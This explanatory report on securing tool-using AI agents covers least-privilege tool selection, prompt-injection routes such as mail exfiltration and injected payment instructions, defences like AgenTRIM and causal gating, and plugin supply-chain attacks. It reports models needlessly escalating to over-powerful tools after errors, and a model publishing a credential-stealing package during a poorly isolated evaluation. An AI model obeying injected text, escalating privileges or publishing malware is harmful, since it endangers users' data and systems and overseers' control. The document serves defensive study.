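OWASP's standard example is an assistant that summarises incoming mail. Its plugin can also send messages, and a hostile email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the plugin has 12 tools:

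| What the tools do | Tools |
|---|---|
| Bring mail into the model's context | List messages, read message, search, open attachment |
| Send something out | Send, reply, forward, create forwarding rule, unsubscribe |
| Change only the mailbox | Save draft, move, delete |

The task needs two of them, "list messages" and "read message". The developer has also connected a web plugin with one tool, which fetches pages so the assistant can follow links in newsletters. The host displays summaries as formatted text, with images and clickable links.

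A route for stolen data combines one way for the attacker's mail to enter the context with one way for data to leave. Four tools bring mail in. Data can leave in eight ways: through any of five mail tools, in the address that the web tool requests, through an image that the host loads, or through a link that the user clicks. There are therefore 4 × 8 = 32 routes.

| After this change | Tools left | Ways in | Ways out | Routes |
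|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Keep only the two mail tools the task needs | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Disconnect the web plugin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Show summaries as plain text, without working links | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing ten mail tools closes 26 of the 32 routes. A reviewer who looked only at the mail plugin would stop there and leave six routes open, which may be no safer than 32 because an attacker needs only one. The assistant has to read mail to do its job, so the designer can eliminate the remaining routes only by closing every exit. Two of those exits were in the host's display and would not have appeared on a list of tools.

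The attacker can still influence the summary, for instance by making it report an unpaid invoice that doesn't exist. The count is also accurate only if the plugin's code does nothing hidden, which was not true of the copied Postmark package.

If users later want help with replies, the designer can restore "save draft" and, as OWASP suggests, have the user review and send each draft. If the user sends a draft without reading it, data can leak that way again.

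### Choosing tools per application, per task or per step

The developer of a mail summariser can fix its tool set in advance because its job doesn't change. A general assistant might book a hotel in the morning and pay a bill in the afternoon, so a fixed set would have to include the tools for both tasks.

| Design | Who chooses, and when | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The developer, before release | Hostile text can't change the choice | The set must cover every task the application handles |
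| Set per task | A model, after reading the user's request | The model chooses before it sees any outside text | It can't foresee what later content will require |
| Set per step | Software around the agent, from the task's progress | Dangerous tools are available only briefly | Hostile text may influence the record of progress |

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed set of tools may block access that a chain of actions needs while also granting sensitive access unrelated to the task.

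*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of choosing tools once per task. Its benchmark simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in all. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but text planted in the data contains an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated account to see which happened. Using a second model as the judge would have been riskier, since an injection might fool it too.

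With a tool filter, the model sees the user's request and the full tool list, but no outside data, and names the tools it expects to need. The host then withholds all the others until the task ends. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. Without a defence, the best-informed version of the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o. The filter worked well because many of the user tasks needed only tools that read data, while the attacker's goal required a tool that writes or sends it.

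### AgenTRIM: a filter and a judge

AgenTRIM chooses again at every step. Before deployment, it labels each tool low-risk if the tool only reads and high-risk if it changes something outside the agent. While the agent runs, the software looks at which tools the model has asked for and applies a simple rule:

| The model asks for | The software makes available |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
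| Only high-risk tools | Just the ones it asked for |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools; high-risk requests have to wait |

A second model then evaluates each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress, which the software draws from the user's request, the calls so far and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. The host runs a high-risk call only if the tool is available at that step and the second model approves the call. The host records refused calls in the agent's context so that the agent doesn't keep retrying them.

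As the table shows, if an injection gets the model to request "send money" and nothing else, the rule makes "send money" available. Only the judge can then stop the payment, and the judge's summary draws partly on tool results that the attacker may have written. This design therefore relies on a model's judgement for safety much more than a fixed list does.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's built-in defences. It completed more user tasks than the unprotected agent, but took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much. Betser and colleagues also compared it with four newer defences. Few attacks succeeded against AgenTRIM, and it completed the most user tasks, but the comparison is loose because the researchers took the other defences' figures from those defences' own papers. Their main results also use only one style of injection. When they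 removed the judge or the progress summary, attacks succeeded more often.

### Causal gating: hiding a tool until something authorises it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) uses planning instead of a judge to decide which tools a model sees. Its method, risk-aware causal gating, shows the model a dangerous tool only if the tool lies on the best path to the goal and a trusted source has already authorised its use.

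Each tool needs a contract, which lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. The software keeps a record of the facts established so far (the state) and scores each possible path to the goal:

score = sum of the tools' costs + λ × sum of their risk penalties

The penalty is 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for a change the user can reverse and 4 for something irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending mail. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk. At each step the software does the following:

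1. If the state already contains the goal, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise it finds the path with the lowest score and takes the tools on that path that can run now.
3. It removes any risky tool whose authorisation is missing from the state.
4. If nothing is left, it shows the least risky trusted tool that can supply the missing authorisation.
5. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tool and asks the user to step in.

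For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the path is to search, read, draft and send. The sending tool stays hidden until the state contains the fact "recipient confirmed". If the user had asked only for a summary, the sending tool would never appear.

If the weight λ is too low, a planner will take dangerous shortcuts. A safe path of six steps, each adding 1 to the score, scores 6, while a single irreversible step scores 1 + 4λ. The planner chooses the lower score, so it takes the safe path only when λ exceeds 1.25. Below that, it picks the shortcut, the authorisation check refuses it, and the task stalls. At λ = 0.5, the method blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

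Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools, using a scripted agent that follows an injected instruction whenever the required tool is visible.

| What the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeed | Simulated tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 29,875 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 3,414 |
| Tools that can run now | 1.51 | 75% | 2,464 |
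| Next tool on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% | 1,252 |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 1,350 |

Choosing tools by relevance removed about 90% of the risky ones but gave no protection here. A tool that sends email is highly relevant to a request about email, so it stays on the list.

The researchers then replaced the scripted agent with seven real models, and causal gating again allowed no injected calls. Shortest-path filtering allowed exactly 25% of them with every model, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The set-up probably explains why the rate did not vary. The filter often leaves the model only one tool, and the test forced a choice where it could, so a model had little opportunity to resist.

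The attack success rate stays at zero only if injected text can't write an authorisation into the state. When the researchers let it forge a recipient's confirmation, the rate went back to 25%. In their example, reading the email confirms the recipient, assuming the software uses verified header data and ignores the body. The sending tool is then visible to the model while Dana's text is in the context, and the method doesn't check what the model sends. The two researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and haven't yet tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

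### What a long tool list costs

In Iyer and Suresh Babu's simulation, showing the agent all 100 tools used about 22 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) as causal gating did. That figure comes from counting the text of the tool definitions, so it estimates overhead rather than actual charges. The simulation does not show whether gating affects accuracy, because the scripted agent completed every task even with all 100 tools in view.

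In November 2025, two vendors published evidence from their own products. Anthropic reported that letting a model search for tools, instead of loading every definition at the start, raised accuracy in its tests with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. GitHub reported that cutting its Copilot coding agent's default tools from 40 to 13 improved results on two programming benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points. Anthropic's figures also suggest that stronger models cope better with long lists, so accuracy may become a weaker reason to keep lists short, but the security benefit doesn't depend on the model's skill.

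Tool search saves tokens but doesn't make an agent safer, because the model can still find and call every tool in the library. A shortlist can also leave out a tool the task needs. The shortlist of ten keyword matches included the required tool at only 82% of the steps where the agent needed it.

### Tasks that filtering can't protect

Some tasks require the same tools as the attack. An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, which is all an attacker needs to steal money. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. The filter's 7.5% failure rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and an attacker who targets only agents that can already pay or send would succeed more often. For these tasks, the defence has to check the recipient and amount in each call.

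For some tasks, nobody can tell in advance which tools the agent will need. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Dana's email requests, the agent can't know whether it needs the calendar or the payment system until it has read the email, and then outside text influences which tools it uses. A filter that selects tools before the agent reads the email will either block the task or have to allow nearly every tool.

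Newer benchmarks give such tasks more weight. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as having longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, where plans change along the way and some instructions in outside text are helpful. A defence that ignores all such instructions would fail the user on these tasks.

Debenedetti and colleagues warn that if a user gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task unlocks the tool the attack needs. Clearing the context between tasks prevents this, but the agent then forgets what the user said before. Removing tools also can't help if the attacker only wants to change the model's answer, for example by adding text to a hotel's listing that makes the model recommend that hotel.

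### When a weaker tool would do

If a designer leaves both a narrow tool and a powerful one available, the model chooses which to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any of the six can complete the task. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the database with no validation. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds.

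The study measured how often a model used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

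Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of over-powerful tools. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to update a personnel record isn't harmful, so learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to choose a less powerful tool for the task.

Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less once tools began to fail. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They tried the instruction, a label on each tool (such as "administer, cost 8/10"), and both together. The table shows how often five of the models used a powerful tool at any point.

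| Model | No help | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 71.7% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 2.4% |

These figures are higher than those of Yang and colleagues for most models because they include cases where the model tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. The original measure excludes those cases, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Including them makes prompting look less effective. By the original measure, the instruction cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 56.6% to 29.8%, but the model still ended up using a powerful tool just as often, only after trying more of the ordinary ones.

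A low rate of powerful tool use can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9% of scenarios without help, but it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is a safe way to fail, but it may not be much more useful to the user.

Yang and colleagues got larger reductions by training small Qwen models. They showed the models examples of patient tool use, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on tests of general ability. The reward scheme gave partial credit for trying every ordinary tool before a powerful one, so some of the reduction may again come from models using powerful tools later rather than avoiding them.

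Even after training, the model chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than a quarter of scenarios. Removing the three powerful tools would have cut that to zero with no loss of function, because the scenarios were designed so that the ordinary tools were always sufficient. Designers of real systems can't always be sure of that. The results also support making narrow tools reliable, since Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios when no tool failed.

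### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Since single tools can be harmless and combinations dangerous, a designer also needs a rule for the set as a whole. Meta published one in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input that an attacker may have written
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

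The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but also covers harm other than data theft, because its last property includes any change of state. The mail summariser needs the first two properties, so the rule forbids it to send, delete or forward mail. An agent that changes production code could have the last two if it reads only text from trusted colleagues.

A fair criticism of the rule is that many useful agents need all three properties. A mail assistant that answers customers, for example, reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and sends replies. Meta says a person or some other reliable check should approve such an agent's actions. The designer can also split the work by starting a new session with an empty context before the agent gains the third property.

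The reply is sound, but it relies on the approval step, where people tend to approve requests without checking them. It works best when the designer also limits what the risky properties allow. For example, the customer assistant could reply only to the address that sent the message and look up only that customer's orders. It would still have all three properties by Meta's definition, but an attacker who wrote to it could obtain little beyond their own data.

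Having only two properties doesn't make an agent safe either. Willison objected that an agent with no access to private data can still do harm if it reads hostile text and can change things. Meta presents its rule as an addition to least privilege and says it doesn't cover mistakes or excessive permissions.

### Permissions that recombine across agents

Agents that share data can together do what their separate permissions were meant to prevent. Suppose the mail summariser, which can no longer send anything, saves its summaries to a shared folder, and another agent turns notes from that folder into posts on the company's public website. Each agent would pass a review on its own, because neither can both read mail and publish. But a hostile email can get the summariser to include private text in a summary, which the other agent can then publish.

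*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such combinations before deployment. Two agents "meet" if one can write something that the other reads, or if they can message each other. Messaging counts as two-way even when only one agent gives orders, because the reply can carry instructions back. The designer draws an arrow from one agent to another if they meet and their permissions lie far enough apart in the organisation. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents reachable by following the arrows can do.

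Parisel measures the distance between two permissions on a tree of the organisation's departments and resources:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and increases with data sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to an operations division at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a permission in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. If two resources share only the organisation as a whole, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88.

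A system must meet three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a set distance. The owner must have explicitly approved every arrow. No connected agents may together hold a forbidden combination, such as one agent that can approve access and another that can use it. In the worked example, a finance agent writes wire transfers and adds entries to a signing queue. An engineering agent reads that queue and a software release manifest. The distance between the wire transfers and the manifest reaches the threshold of about 0.22, so the analysis flags the pair, although a review of either agent's permissions alone might have found nothing odd.

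No measurements accompany the theory, and the owner has to supply the tree, the sensitivity labels and the thresholds. The theory measures distance within the organisation, not the severity of an action. If the mail summariser and the website publisher both sit deep inside one marketing department, their distance could fall well below the threshold, and the analysis would draw no arrow between them. Lowering the threshold would catch the pair, but also many harmless pairs that someone would have to review. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined permissions as one of the two main gaps in the security of tool-using agents.

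## Approving plugins and keeping the approved list current

Even a short tool list is unsafe if the plugins that supply the tools are unsafe. The copied Postmark package offered a plain mail-sending tool that a careful designer might well have kept, but it blind-copied every message to a stranger. An organisation therefore has to decide whose plugins it will run, and in which versions, and check that the approved versions are still the ones running months later.

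### What "trusted plugin" can mean

People call a plugin trusted for at least four different reasons, and each protects against different attacks.

| Reason for trust | What somebody has checked | What this stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known publisher | The account belongs to the organisation it names | Look-alikes, such as the copied Postmark package | A genuine publisher whose account an attacker has taken over |
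| Reviewed code | A reviewer has read one version's code and tool descriptions | Hostile code and instructions that the reviewer recognises | Whatever the reviewer missed, and every later version |
| Verified origin | The file came from that publisher and nobody altered it on the way | Tampering between publisher and user | Malicious code that went in before publication |
| Unchanged since review | The code and descriptions in use match the reviewed ones | Changes after approval, as in the WhatsApp demonstration | Flaws that were already there at the review |

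Only a comparison with an earlier, reviewed version would have exposed the infected Postman package. Approval also does little to protect against hostile content. GitHub's official MCP server could have passed all four checks, but Invariant still extracted private data through it.

The last property is hard to establish for a plugin that runs on a vendor's machines. A customer can compare the tool descriptions it receives with the ones it reviewed, but it can't see the code behind them, and the vendor can change that code at any time. The NSA recommends running MCP servers locally where possible, which is good advice partly because the customer can then check what is running.

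### The allow-by-exception rule

NIST's control on least functionality has an enhancement, CM-7(5), that covers this decision. myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software* lists three steps for an organisation: identify the programs authorised to run on a system, deny all others by default, and review the list at an interval the organisation chooses. NIST includes the enhancement in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. Requirement 03.04.08 of SP 800-171r3 has the same three steps for companies that hold sensitive government information.

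FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, requires a review "at least quarterly or when there is a change", according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*. For plugins, the review after a change matters more than the quarterly one. The malicious Postmark version appeared, carried out its attack and disappeared from the registry well within a single quarter.

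NIST lets an organisation limit its list to specific versions or sources, and suggests breaking software down into smaller parts, such as modules, scripts and APIs. Plugins need this finer detail because many local MCP servers are scripts that run on a general-purpose interpreter, such as Node.js or Python. If a company's control software recognises only the interpreter, approving the interpreter approves every plugin that runs on it.

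NIST also lists updates to existing software and downloads from approved "app stores" as installations that organisations commonly permit. Both need more care with plugins, because an update can make a harmless plugin malicious and a marketplace may do little vetting.

### From request to removal

An approval process that covers a plugin's whole life has seven steps:

1. A member of staff requests a plugin, naming the task, the tools the task needs and the data they will reach.
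2. A reviewer reads the code, the tool descriptions and any skills in the package, and finds out who maintains it.
3. A tester runs the plugin in isolation, with invented data and no real credentials.
4. An administrator enters the exact version and its source on the allow list.
5. The host refuses to load anything that isn't on the list.
6. Any change in the code, descriptions or permissions sends the plugin back to step 2.
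7. An administrator removes the plugin when nobody needs it or when it becomes suspect.

Least functionality is easiest to apply when someone requests a new plugin, because one already on the approved list may do the job. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises restricting who may enable plugins as well as which ones. It also suggests asking a marketplace how it reviews add-ons, how fast it removes malicious ones and how it warns users. A review of the plugin itself would miss one trick the Centre describes, in which the plugin's page tells the user to first install malware presented as a "helper" from an outside link.

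For the review, the NSA advises organisations to use their strictest level of code audit, particularly for newer integrations. It also warns that maintainers have abandoned many popular MCP servers, including some that work with file systems and web browsers. An abandoned server may pass the review, but nobody will fix flaws found later.

Tool descriptions need as much attention as code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the other "Five Eyes" countries (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), asks developers to write them in a standard format without persuasive language. According to the guide, models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If the organisation writes its own descriptions and the host shows the model only those, hidden instructions in the originals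 can't reach the model.

Testing plugins is risky because the tester runs code that may be malicious. The testing tools can also be vulnerable. According to the NSA, MCP-Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers under development, had a flaw that let attackers run code on the tester's machine until version 0.14.1 fixed it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a security evaluation whose isolation had failed, during which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on Python's main public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the stolen credentials gave access to further systems. A test machine should therefore hold nothing worth stealing and have no open route to the internet.

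Passing a test also doesn't rule out an attacker who waits to add malicious code until a later version. The copied Postmark package would have passed in each of its first fifteen versions.

### Enforcing the list in the host

If the allow list is only a policy document, staff and agents can both ignore it. The host has to consult the list, and neither the user nor the agent should be able to edit the copy it consults.

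The Five Eyes guide warns against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that has gone stale. For plugins, this means the host should compare the plugin it is about to load with the approved list every time. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises *SkillHarm*, a benchmark by Ning and colleagues with 879 attacks built on 71 skills. Poisoned skills with a fixed payload succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and skills that rewrote their own content after installation to do harm later succeeded in 69.3%. A check at installation would miss those later changes.

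Descriptions need the same treatment. A host can save the tool list the reviewer approved and compare it with the list the server sends. Since an honest server's list no longer varies between connections, any difference is worth investigating. If a tool or parameter is new, or a description has been reworded, the host should block the plugin until someone has reviewed the change. Asking the user to accept the change is a weaker safeguard, because the user is in the middle of a task and wants the tool to work.

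A list of plugins also leaves out the ordinary software packages that an agent installs while it works. Trent reports a September 2026 intrusion, investigated by the security company Mandiant, in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. The attacker then released a self-spreading program that reached roughly 100 of the victim's internal code repositories. Attackers can also register package names that models tend to invent and wait for an agent to install one. Trent recommends sending every package installation through an internal proxy with its own allow list.

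### Removing a plugin

Uninstalling may not be enough, because some malware writes commands into an AI tool's configuration, outside the package. These commands remain after the package is removed and run whenever a session starts. The Isle of Man centre lists four actions for a suspect plugin: disabling it, replacing its tokens and credentials, reviewing the logs, and working out what it had access to. The last two depend on records the organisation was already keeping before the incident.

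### Names, signatures and hashes

Each entry on an allow list has to identify a plugin, and some identifiers are much easier to fake than others. NIST's 2015 *Guide to Application Whitelisting* compares identifiers for ordinary programs ("whitelist" is the older word for an allow list).

| The list identifies software by | Where it breaks |
|---|---|
| Folder | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a program |
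| File name | An attacker can replace the file and keep the name |
| Publisher's signature | The publisher's other products and its old, flawed versions also pass |
| Hash | Every legitimate update changes it |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. If one character of the file changes, so does the hash, and nobody can practically build a different file with the same hash. A digital signature also links the file to its publisher, who signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

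A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it hasn't changed since, while a matching hash on an allow list shows that the file is the one somebody approved. Neither is evidence that the file is safe. An attacker who takes over the publisher's release process may be able to release a malicious version with a valid signature.

NIST recommends combining signatures and hashes. When an update arrives, the organisation confirms the signature and then adds the new hash to its list. For plugins, it should also review the changes before adding the hash. It also has to remove old hashes, or the list will keep permitting versions with known flaws.

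Version pinning applies the same idea at installation by accepting only one exact, identified version. It is strongest when the identifier is a hash, because a version number or a label such as "latest" is only a name someone has attached to the code.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) could install the wrong code for a pinned plugin.

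A plugin marketplace for these agents is essentially a catalogue that lists where to fetch each plugin, often from a repository that the plugin's author controls. The catalogue pins a plugin by listing the 40-character hash of one commit, a saved snapshot of the code. A reviewer reads that snapshot, and every user is then supposed to get exactly the same code.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the snapshot by its hash but never checked that the code they received matched it. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore make the request return different code, which the agent would install while reporting a normal, pinned installation. The agents lacked a final comparison, though the hash and the review were both sound. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix in which the agent identifies the code it received and stops unless it matches the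 pin.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click". Trent explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that the user installed long ago. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as a dishonest author or by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over ownership of the project. In earlier research, AIR counted 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that attackers could hijack through their repositories.

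The four makers responded very differently.

| Agent | Position by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages. The changelog for Codex mentions the new check, but none of the nine items in the release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code describes it. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four makers and no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

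The NSA tells organisations to watch CVE listings, makers' advisories and issue trackers for flaws in MCP software. A team that did the same for its coding agents, and waited for a CVE number or an advisory before updating, would have had no warning of this flaw. Only teams that kept their agents up to date had the fix before the flaw became public. The inventory therefore has to include the version of each host as well as each plugin.

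AIR argues that no marketplace can fully close the gap, because the agent resolves the pin to code. A marketplace could accept only repository services that block one form of the trick, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, which failed in a slightly different way. The argument seems right for public marketplaces but is probably too strong for a company's private catalogue. That catalogue can point to the company's own copy of the reviewed snapshot, so the plugin's author no longer controls where the agent fetches code from. AIR has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells its own marketplace and filter, and it says customers of those products were not affected.

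### What registries check

A plugin's presence in a registry is weaker evidence for approving it than many users probably assume. The official MCP Registry, which was still a preview in July 2026, holds descriptions of servers and pointers to their code, but not the code itself. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers must prove they own the namespace (the first part of a server's name) through a GitHub account or an internet domain. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the publishing rules, also describes a check on who owns the package an entry points to.

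These checks make it hard to publish under Postmark's own domain, but they don't prevent someone from publishing a similar-sounding mail plugin under their own namespace. A user who reads only the last part of the name may not notice the difference.

The MCP Registry leaves it to others to scan server code. Before the registry launched in 2025, one of its maintainers told Socket that the team had postponed code scanning and defenses against tool poisoning until later versions. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and says that moderators remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so servers that are badly written, overly powerful or abandoned can stay.

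According to Tyk's *What is an MCP Registry?*, the official guidance is that hosts should use curated or private registries rather than the official MCP registry directly. The NSA likewise suggests using registry software to list approved servers for internal use. An organisation can then use its private registry as the allow list, with each entry recording a completed review.

Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, runs a curated catalogue of this kind. It pins each MCP server to a specific commit. An automated process checks for newer commits every night and opens a request to move the pin when it finds one, which leaves a record that others can inspect. A change like the single line that made the copied Postmark package malicious would stand out to anyone who read the request. If people approve requests out of habit, the catalogue will move to the malicious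 commit about a day after the attacker publishes it.

Docker also signs its packages, and a user can check the signature against Docker's public key and a public log of signatures. Docker's published example runs this check on a package labelled "latest". A valid signature proves that the package came from Docker, but the label is reassigned with each release, so a user who wants the reviewed version has to request it by hash.

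### Scanning plugins for hostile content

A scanner can check many plugins quickly and flag suspicious ones for a person to examine. Its usefulness depends on how rare malicious plugins are, and the published figures on skills differ widely. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue and over a third had some flaw. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%, with more than half of those traced to a single attacker. The two results are compatible because Snyk's figure includes honest mistakes by developers, such as exposed passwords, while the later figure counts only skills proven malicious and so is a minimum.

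When malicious skills are that rare, most alarms will be false unless the scanner very rarely flags harmless ones. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (both rates are invented). Among 100,000 skills, 157 of them malicious, it would raise about 141 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so a reviewer would open about 15 flagged skills for each malicious one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag no more than about 0.14% of the harmless skills. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary plugins, because a high detection rate alone doesn't show how many alarms will be false.

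Skills are also hard to scan for threats. Traditional scanners look for known patterns in code, and Trent notes that they often miss instructions written as prose. Whether an instruction is legitimate or hostile may also depend on what the skill is for. For example, "Upload the file to this address" is normal in a backup skill but alarming in a spelling checker.

Agents rarely notice poisoned skill files. In one experiment that Daniel Vaughan describes, two coding agents, Qwen Code and Gemini CLI, explicitly recognised a poisoned skill file as a danger in only 1.99% of runs. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent never engaged with the file. Another study hid malicious logic in the code examples of a skill's documentation, and between 11.6% and 33.5% of attacks got through even strong defences. Documentation therefore belongs in the review too, since an agent may copy and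 run an example that a human reader would skip.

### Inventories and plugins nobody approved

An allow list is a record of what should be running. To learn what is running, an organisation needs an inventory, and requirement 03.04.10 in SP 800-171r3 asks it to update that inventory with every installation, removal and update. For plugins, a useful entry would contain:

- the plugin's name, source, exact version and hash
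- the host it runs in, and that host's version
- the tools switched on, and the services and data they reach
- the person responsible for it
- its patch history and known security problems
- the date of the last review

The NSA asks for versions, patch history and known concerns, and the Isle of Man centre asks for a record of what each plugin connects to. The other fields are included because of the attacks. For example, if an entry doesn't name a responsible person, nobody will report that the plugin is no longer used.

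The Five Eyes guide asks for a trusted registry of third-party components and an allow list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. It warns that an incomplete or outdated list can give an agent unintended access. For procurement, it points to software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. When a common component is found to be infected, these lists make it possible to identify the plugins that contain it within minutes. They don't help with undiscovered malicious code, and they don't cover text that a server sends while it is running.

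The NSA recommends regular network scans for MCP servers to find plugins that never went through approval. The scans should look for servers that accept requests without a login, have known flaws, run outside the approved process or have unregulated connections to the internet. Servers may change the network port they use, so the NSA suggests comparing each scan with the previous one. Many MCP servers run inside a program on one laptop and open no port, so a network scan can easily miss them. Finding them requires software on the laptop that reads the hosts' configuration files.

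A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they hadn't known about, and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months, according to TechInformed. Token Security, which sells security for agents and other software identities, commissioned the survey. The 82% is a share of organisations, so a company with one unknown agent counts the same as a company with hundreds. The figure is also for agents rather than plugins, though an organisation that doesn't know about an agent is unlikely to have reviewed its plugins.

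Organisations that want a detailed US standard for this will have to wait, because in early December 2026 the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the versions for agents as proposals. The project took that name in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

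### The cost of a strict list

A strict list needs continual maintenance. NIST's 2015 guide warns that this takes trained staff, and that software can stop working if a patched version arrives before its hash is on the list. The guide recommends first running the control in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. For plugins, these logs also show which unapproved ones people rely on.

The review workload depends largely on the number of plugins. Suppose a company has approved 40 plugins, each plugin releases a new version every two weeks, and reviewing the changes takes 45 minutes. The company would have to do 20 reviews a week, which would take 15 hours. With 12 plugins, it would do six reviews in four and a half hours. A company that can't spare 15 hours a week will probably start approving updates without reading the changes, so a short list is safer partly because the company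 has time to review the updates.

NIST describes a shortcut in which an administrator names a trusted updater or publisher, and whatever that party installs is approved automatically. This removes the delay by skipping the review, so it would have let in the infected Postman package.

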